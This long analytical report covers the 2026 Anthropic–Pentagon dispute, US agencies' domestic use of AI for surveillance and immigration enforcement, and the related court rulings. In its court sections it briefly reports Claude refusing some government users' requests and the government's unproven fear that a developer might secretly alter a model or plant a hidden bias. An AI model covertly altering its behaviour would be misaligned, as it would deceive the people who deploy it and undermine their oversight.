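Supplying allied democracies would do more for defence. The democratic-lead argument is about democracies in general, so a supplier that no longer trusted the US government could try to strengthen Britain, Japan or Taiwan instead. But an American company might need the government's permission to do so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Allies also share intelligence with the United States, so the agencies the company had refused to supply might still benefit. And if AI weakens safeguards wherever governments use it, the allies' citizens would face the same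 danger.

Other critics would rather slow the race down. The same Fortune article described a letter in which AI company staff called for internationally coordinated tools for pacing AI development. The usual objection is that a pause would give China the advantage. Some experts propose an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept limits and each can verify that the other keeps them. If verification worked, neither country would have to fall behind, and officials could no longer cite the race to justify every new power.

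But the US government would have to negotiate the agreement and enforce it at home. It would need to inspect the large AI developers and know what they were building, which would give the executive more control over AI. Critics who distrust this administration would then have to rely on Congress and the courts to supervise the inspectors.

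## What governments do with AI at home, and what the law allows

The Pentagon called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, while Amodei thought some of it was legal. Contracts, court filings and rulings suggest each was partly right. US agencies already use AI on people inside the country, mainly to enforce immigration law. The best-documented cases come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was not a party to the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. The law forbids some ways a government could collect data for mass surveillance, but no court has directly decided whether it forbids buying the data, which was Amodei's example.

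### Software for finding people to deport

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents on US immigration policy, ICE added the work to an existing contract and cited executive orders as the basis. ICE wanted the platform to help it identify and arrest the people it most wanted to remove, such as gang members and visitors who had overstayed their visas. The platform was also meant to give ICE "near real-time visibility" of people who leave the country on their own and to make deportations more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that the contract runs through 2027. The contract shows what ICE ordered, but not how well the product works or how many people it covers.

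ICE officers also use a Palantir tool called ELITE. 404 Media's *ELITE*, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a map of people ICE might deport, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the tool to find places where many such people may live. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the dossiers include a photo and a date of birth. DHS has since listed ELITE in its 2025 inventory of AI uses. FedScoop reported from the inventory that the tool uses generative AI to extract information from records such as "rap sheets and warrants". DHS has therefore confirmed the tool and its use of AI, while the map and the scores are known from leaked documents.

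The most troubling evidence concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ELITE used Medicaid data to work out where people live. Six months later, NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* described court filings about a transfer that same January. Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people, and ICE had passed it on to Palantir. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general revealed this in a lawsuit they had brought the year before over data sharing between the two agencies. Palantir told NPR that the dataset was gone. The filings are good evidence of the transfer, but we can't tell from the transfer alone how many arrests it led to.

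Whether agencies may merge their databases depends on the data and the people in it. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars a federal agency from disclosing someone's records without their consent. But it has many exceptions, including "routine uses" that the agency itself announces, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. In the Medicaid case, officials sent ICE the data despite limits on what it could have. The public found out only because a lawsuit was already under way.

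ICE also uses large language models, the kind of AI that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, to sort tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* says that a model summarises each tip and helps staff find the urgent ones sooner. DHS classifies the system as "not high-impact". The government reserves the "high impact" label for AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions" that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). By putting one tip above another, the model may affect whom officers visit first, although DHS can argue that its staff still read the tips and make the decisions.

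FedScoop reported that Palantir runs ICE's tip system on commercially available models. A developer can therefore end up helping ICE without signing a contract with it, and has less control over which agencies use its models than over which contracts it signs.

All of these systems are used domestically, but not all of them are mass surveillance. Tip sorting starts with an accusation against somebody. The "Hurricane Score", a risk model described by Tech Policy Press, predicts whether noncitizens already under ICE supervision will "fail to comply". The Medicaid transfer comes much closer to mass surveillance, because it put millions of patients' data in a deportation agency's files without any individual suspicion.

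### Face recognition and protesters

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found in federal records that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, though one person may have many. According to Bloomberg News, agents have used the databases while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

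Tech Policy Press relayed a case in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, even though ICE had called its results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. Government use of face recognition is also expanding beyond this app. ICE signed a contract with the face-recognition company Clearview AI in September 2025, and two months later Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave state and local police a face-recognition app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

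Whether DHS keeps a database of protesters is still disputed. A letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) describes a video in which an ICE officer said he would add someone to a "nice little database" and that the person was now considered a "domestic terrorist". At a House hearing in March 2026, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, denied that the department was creating one. The officer may have been describing a real system or trying to scare someone. Such intimidation could deter protest even if the database did not exist.

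Congress has passed no general law on face recognition by police or federal agents, and the Fourth Amendment offers little protection for what people show in public. Federal policy does require agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI. DHS reported 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement for 2025. But FedScoop found that when DHS revised its inventory, it removed everything it had written about managing the risks of one high-impact tool. A critic of the change conceded that little was lost, because each deleted entry had read "in-progress".

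### Visa holders' social media

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Officials described the plan, so there is little doubt about the intention, but AI's actual role is much less clear. At a trial that July, a homeland security official testified that his team had looked into more than 5,000 people, and that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists.

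The Constitution protects people from being punished for what they post better than it protects them from having the government read it. The secretary of state has wide legal discretion to revoke visas, but in September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government's policy of arresting and deporting noncitizen students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Officials may still read public posts, and Nextgov found that DHS's law enforcement uses of AI include "Open Source and Social Media Analysis."

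### Britain and France

In Britain, South Wales Police scanned faces at public events and compared them with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found this unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The court did not ban the technology, and British police have since used it far more widely under new policies.

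Before French police began using AI on camera footage for the 2024 Paris Olympics, parliament passed a law allowing them to use it to spot events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The law forbade face recognition in the scheme and said the experiment was to end in March 2025. The two countries show that democracies with quite different governments use AI on their residents, and that a legislature can set limits in advance. Neither shows that using AI this way leads to repression.

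### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment's rules on warrants and probable cause apply only if the government has conducted a "search" in the legal sense. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly decided this by asking whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

For decades, US law recognized no reasonable expectation of privacy in most information people gave to companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had voluntarily revealed his cheques and deposit slips to his bank and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, made some sense when a bank held cheques and a phone company held lists of numbers, but companies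 now hold detailed records of where people go and what they read.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that accessing seven days of such records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and people need a phone to take part in modern society. But it called the decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

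In June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service had recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google eventually gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

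The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to opt in to something. A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the police had conducted a search, but his reason was that the records were Chatrie's own papers.

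In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito replied that the data covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in to sharing it. He also thought the decision would change nothing for Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says he was probably right about that, since courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. So Americans now have stronger rights over their location data, but a person whose rights the police violate may still get no remedy.

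### Buying the data instead of demanding it

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved data that companies had to hand over. An agency can also buy similar data from a broker. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways in which brokers get a phone's location. Some pay app developers to include a small piece of code that sends the location to the broker, sometimes while the app is closed. Others get it from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advert, potential buyers receive a request that can include the phone's coordinates and advertising ID, and they can keep this information even if they lose the auction.

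CBP and ICE have bought phone location data from the brokers Venntel and Babel Street. In 2022 the ACLU published records of CBP's purchases from Venntel. They included hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could obtain. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, confirmed in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024 that the agency bought records of internet traffic inside the United States. These records show which computers connected to each other, not what people wrote.

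The agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment limits what the government can force a company to disclose, and that buying data doesn't force anyone to disclose it. Their defenders can add that it would be odd if advertisers could buy a dataset that the police could not. Amodei pointed out that the intelligence agencies themselves admit that these purchases raise privacy concerns.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares agencies that buy people's data to police who have no warrant and pay a landlord $100 for a tenant's spare key. *Chatrie* makes this comparison more persuasive. Kagan wrote that doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do" does not amount to sharing private information for companies to pass freely to the government. If people keep their expectation of privacy when Google holds the data, it is hard to see why they should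 lose it because an agency pays. The government's best reply may be that some users agreed to terms that allow a sale, whereas Google did not sell Chatrie's data.

As Resch notes, no court appears to have decided the question squarely. This is partly because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so they rarely have a chance to challenge the purchase. *Chatrie* may encourage more purchases. Google stopped storing Location History on its servers in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Criminal Legal News reports that federal agencies are buying advertising data to get much the same information without a warrant.

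Congress could settle the matter but has not. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026 members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require warrants for such purchases. Its supporters include Republicans who worry about government power, such as Warren Davidson of Ohio, who told NPR that no judge would grant a warrant for such a broad sweep.

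### Section 702

The other large gap concerns messages the government collects while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. Instead, a special court approved the general procedures once a year. The government estimated it had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that person's side of the conversation too. FBI agents can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

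Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers say that in March the court approved the programme for a year, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

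Six days before the surveillance law lapsed, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", that would authorise surveillance to fill the gap. If a president can replace an expired surveillance law with an order, a promise to follow the law depends even more on how the president's lawyers interpret the law.

The government has a serious case for keeping Section 702. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. The programme also fits the democratic-lead argument, since it targets foreigners and may well help against China. The FBI's own figures also do not suggest that its agents search for Americans indiscriminately. *The restoration of FISA Section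 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and that Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024.

The 2025 total was still about a third higher than the previous year's. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, warned that the FBI does not track all of its searches. She also objected that the same 2024 law let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

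AI could make such counts less meaningful. They record how often someone searches for an American, but a model that read the whole collection and sorted it by subject might turn up Americans' messages without anyone entering an American's name. It is unclear whether that would count as a search. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that campaigns against the programme, says the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on purchased data. An advocate's claim about plans is weaker evidence than an official record of a system in use.

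Congress disagrees mainly over whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans. A House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the law unchanged, while a Senate bill, S. 3893, would add a warrant requirement and narrow the range of companies that must help. A federal judge in Brooklyn has held that the FBI should have had a warrant for such searches in one terrorism case, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

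Support for renewal does not follow party lines. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing that move. The groups expect more leverage in the next Congress, which may also be why supporters of renewal without reforms are in a hurry.

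### What it would cost to read everyone's records

Collecting data on everyone has been possible for years, but reading it all was too expensive. AI makes reading it much cheaper, as a rough calculation shows. The United States has about 260 million adults. Suppose an agency holds about 3,750 words of text on each of them. That is roughly 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so a model would have to read 1.3 trillion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, that would cost about $650,000.

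An analyst who spent one hour on each file would need 260 million hours, or about 130,000 working years. At $50 an hour, that would cost $13 billion, 20,000 times as much as the model. The conclusion does not depend much on the model's price. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. At that price the total would be $6.5 million, still less than a quarter of what ICE agreed to pay for ImmigrationOS.

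This estimate leaves out the cost of buying the data, matching it to the right people and storing it securely. It also leaves out the text the model writes, which developers charge more for than the text it reads, although a 200-token summary of each person would add only $130,000 at $2.50 per million tokens. Running the exercise every day for a year would cost about $237 million at the lower reading price. At 720 readings a day, Google's Location History could fill a person's 5,000-token file in less than a day, so ordinary software would have to condense the records first.

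Checking for errors could cost more than the computing. If the model wrongly flagged one adult in a hundred, it would produce 2.6 million false leads, and spending an hour checking each one would take 1,300 working years. A government that cared about accuracy would still need a lot of people, some of whom might object or talk to a journalist, but one that mainly wanted to intimidate its opponents could skip the checking.

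The calculation does not show that any agency has done this, but it suggests that the expense of doing it no longer protects people much, so they depend more on the law.

### How far "it is already illegal" holds

Suppose an agency bought a year of location data on every adult, had a model summarise each person's movements, and asked for a list of everyone who had attended protests against the president. Most people would call that mass surveillance. Whether it is illegal depends on whether one means buying the data, summarising it or listing the protesters.

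The purchase might violate the Fourth Amendment after *Chatrie*, but no court has said so. The Pentagon's rules for its intelligence agencies limit the collection of information about Americans, but they treat information that the public can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect. The summaries would be even harder to challenge, because courts usually ask how the government obtained a record and much less often what it did with the record afterwards. An agency that holds data lawfully can generally analyse it, and few existing rules distinguish between a clerk who reads ten files and a model that reads 260 million.

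The Privacy Act would be a clearer obstacle to the list of protesters, because it restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it has an exception for authorised law enforcement and does not cover foreign students or undocumented immigrants. Officials would violate the First Amendment if they punished people for protesting, but by then they would already have the list.

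The Pentagon was therefore right that the law forbids some kinds of mass surveillance. It could not lawfully tap every American's phone, or make phone companies hand over everyone's movements without a warrant. It was wrong if it meant that the law forbids everything an ordinary person would call mass surveillance. Legal protection is weakest when the government buys data in bulk and analyses it, and AI makes that analysis easier. Courts could close much of this gap by applying *Chatrie* to purchases, or Congress could by requiring warrants for them. Until one of them does, a government client with an "any lawful use" term can argue that it may buy Americans' data and have the model analyse all of it.

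## Whether courts, Congress and elections still restrain the government

Because the law leaves the government room to buy and analyse Americans' data, the democratic-lead argument depends heavily on whether other institutions can find out what the executive is doing and stop it. Anthropic's lawsuits tested the courts, although the judges had to decide whether the government could shut out a supplier that refused its terms, and did not rule on surveillance. A judge in California found the government's actions illegal. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation that Pete Hegseth had made under a different law.

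### Two laws behind the designation

Hegseth based his finding of 3 March 2026 on two statutes, one of them from 2018. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade body that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the company therefore had to sue twice. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 law.

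| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who may use the law | The secretary of war, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for its information technology |
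| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under the 2018 law, the agency must also warn the supplier and let it respond before excluding it, unless national security makes the matter urgent. The 2010 law doesn't require this, but the secretary must explain the decision to committees of Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Judge Rita Lin found that Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March contained the government's whole rationale.

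### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Lin temporarily blocked President Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law. She let the Pentagon stop using Claude and move to other suppliers, provided it did so lawfully. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

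In August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her free speech ruling depended on whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have done the same without them.

On the first question, Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied largely on the officials' own words. Michael had complained in his memorandum that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and had listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. They also announced the penalty on social media before the formal process had begun, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of a critic.

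On the second question, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that Anthropic had kept the Pentagon's trust for two years with both limits in place, and that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also cited a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. She reasoned that if this was the fear, Anthropic could not have avoided the penalty by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This point is weaker than her others because Hegseth had offered Anthropic almost exactly that deal on 24 February.

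Lin found little evidence for the security risk itself. A deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Nothing in the record explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias. The government had also kept seeking Anthropic's help. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on a newer model, Mythos. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

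She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty, because the government had not shown that it needed to act urgently. Anthropic saw some of the documents behind the designation only after it had sued. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors under the 2010 law, and its record contained nothing about which milder measures it had considered. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some of its claims against individual agencies.

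Lin is a Biden appointee, but criticism of the government's case also came from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) wrote that the ruling illustrated the problems that arise when officials make "flimsy allegations" about security and attack businesses on social media.

### The appeals court's ruling for the government

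Lin's injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation, and on 8 April a three-judge panel refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

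On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both.

The case depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant the law for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority used a dictionary definition of "manipulate", "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something. On this reading, when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it manipulates the product to deny the Pentagon some of its functions, which is enough to create a supply chain risk.

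Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", but saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic also said that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber".

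The majority needed evidence that Claude might fail the Pentagon, and cited two examples. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's limits covered an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform. Lin had considered similar evidence, including the refusals at the CDC, and found it weak.

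At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had also worried that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government reported that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is true, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability were enough to justify excluding a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude every AI supplier it has.

The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice, citing urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and rejected it on 3 June. It also accepted that Hegseth could pass over milder measures because he preferred "a clean break" to examining every contractor's use of Claude.

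### Whether the government punished speech

The D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether his decision was legal, and that even his angriest post was mainly about the contract.

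The timing of the penalty cannot settle this disagreement. Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same public statement on 26 February, so the penalty announced the next day could have been a response to either. Hegseth had already threatened the designation in an ultimatum on 24 February and made it depend on the contract, which supports Katsas. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin, because they would have been irrelevant if only the contract mattered.

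The breadth of the measures also supports her. A dispute over one Pentagon contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute could more plausibly explain.

The two courts also divided the burden of proof differently. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, the government had to show that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. This difference can decide a case when officials have mixed motives, as they probably did here.

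### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing, she had called it "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In her dissent, she read "manipulate" in light of the list it ends, which includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. The law's history also persuaded her that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". A company that openly writes a limit into its contract and then keeps to it is doing something quite different. She did not need to decide the free speech claim.

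Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give the secretary what he wanted or "risk being designated a national security threat", Bot Mutiny reported. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety filters on the model it supplies to the Pentagon. On the majority's reading, a secretary who came to dislike those filters could call them manipulation too.

The majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 but "any person" in 2018, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But "any person" defines who can pose a risk, and Henderson's argument was about what that person has to do. Her reading still allows for a broader law, since it would cover a disloyal employee at an American company as well as a foreign spy. The majority's reading covers almost any supplier whose software refuses a request, and the remaining safeguards are weak if a secretary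 can satisfy them by preferring to cut ties completely. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat from the one the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

### Why both rulings stand for now

The two rulings can coexist because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The court could accept that Anthropic is not an adversary intent on subversion and still hold that the company is a person who manipulates its product. Neither court has to follow the other, since appeals from Lin's court go to a different appeals court.

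The free speech findings are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the designation under the 2010 law was retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation in a separate designation that Hegseth made of the same company on the same day. An appeals court could attribute part of the difference to the different burdens of proof and the wider measures Lin reviewed, but it would still have to decide why Hegseth acted.

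The government is not allowed to enforce Trump's order to all agencies or Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including its contractors' work for it. Anthropic has therefore regained the right to sell to the rest of the government, but not to the Pentagon, with which it fell out.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's and that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported.

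The D.C. Circuit had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and whichever side loses can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

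Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, so they depend on officials who can see classified programmes and report on them. The second Trump administration has weakened several of these watchdogs.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on Americans' rights. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records, which government lawyers had defended for years, lacked a proper legal basis. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. Two of them sued and won at first, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the removals to stand while the case continued.

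The same month, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

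The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses AI on people in the United States more visibly than the Pentagon does. It kept its inspector general, but in March 2025 it moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which handled complaints from the public.

All this makes abuse of AI harder to discover, though it doesn't prove that any agency has abused it. It also weakens the argument that suppliers can rely on the government's own overseers to deal with abuse. An inspector who keeps the job only as long as the president allows may be slower to investigate.

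### Congress and the 2026 midterms

The 2010 law requires the secretary to explain each designation to congressional committees, but this restrains him only if the committees are willing to act on what he tells them. Hegseth sent the required letters. Lin found that they did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and it was Anthropic's lawsuit that exposed the weakness of Hegseth's case.

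Congress has also been slow to legislate. Members have proposed safeguards for military AI and a warrant requirement for government purchases from data brokers, but the limits on surveillance in the Pentagon's AI contracts still come from existing law and negotiation with suppliers. Republicans controlled both houses throughout the dispute, and few of them wanted to confront a president of their own party, although Thom Tillis criticised the Pentagon's conduct.

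Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee could call Hegseth and Michael to testify, demand the AI companies' unpublished contracts, and ask DHS how it uses the data it buys. It could also attach limits to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

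The new majority's power has limits. Trump can veto a bill on AI surveillance, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He can also resist subpoenas, and enforcing them in court may take years. Not all Democrats want tighter surveillance law, as their intelligence leaders showed by supporting the renewal of Section 702.

Still, the election is some of the best evidence for the view that a supplier can trust a democracy to correct itself. The president's party lost control of Congress while its officials were demanding unrestricted AI, and nothing comparable could happen in China. The election is weaker evidence about surveillance, because voters chose between parties on many issues and could not judge programmes they had never heard of.

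### How researchers measure American democracy

Several groups try to measure how well a democracy's checks on its government work. The best known is V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks experts on each country questions such as whether the government complies with court rulings and whether the legislature would investigate officials who broke the law. Usually at least five experts answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for some being stricter than others. V-Dem combines the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive.

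In its March 2026 report, which covered 2025, V-Dem downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. Its measure of how far Congress restrains the president fell steeply, while its measures of elections held up much better. That pattern fits the record above, where voters restrained the president's party after Congress had mostly declined to. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found a similar drop, with their average rating of US democracy falling from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025.

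Both measures depend on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic without conditions getting worse. Researchers at V-Dem replied that leaders now often weaken democracy in ways that counting election results would miss, such as pressuring judges and the press.

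Little and Meng's objection was about worldwide averages, so it does not refute the American score, but it is a reason to prefer evidence from particular events, where available, to a single number. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors and his party's loss in the midterms are facts that do not depend on an expert survey. The index is more useful for comparing countries, and the United States still scores far above China even after its score fell.

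### Whether the checks worked

On the hopeful reading, the courts did their job. Within weeks, Lin stopped a president's order to the whole federal government, and government lawyers contested her decision in court rather than ignoring it. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, including one from former heads of the armed services and one from 149 former judges. Only one, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. Critics of the president evidently still felt able to oppose him in public. Anthropic's defeat in Washington also fits this reading, because independent courts sometimes rule for the government, and Katsas and Rao gave public reasons that another court can reject.

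On the bleaker reading, the government got most of what it wanted. The Pentagon has excluded Claude since March. Lin's final judgment came less than a week before the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing it, and by then eight other companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth could frighten other suppliers without having the law on his side, because every supplier has seen that refusing the Pentagon can mean months of litigation and lost contracts, even for a company that wins half its case.

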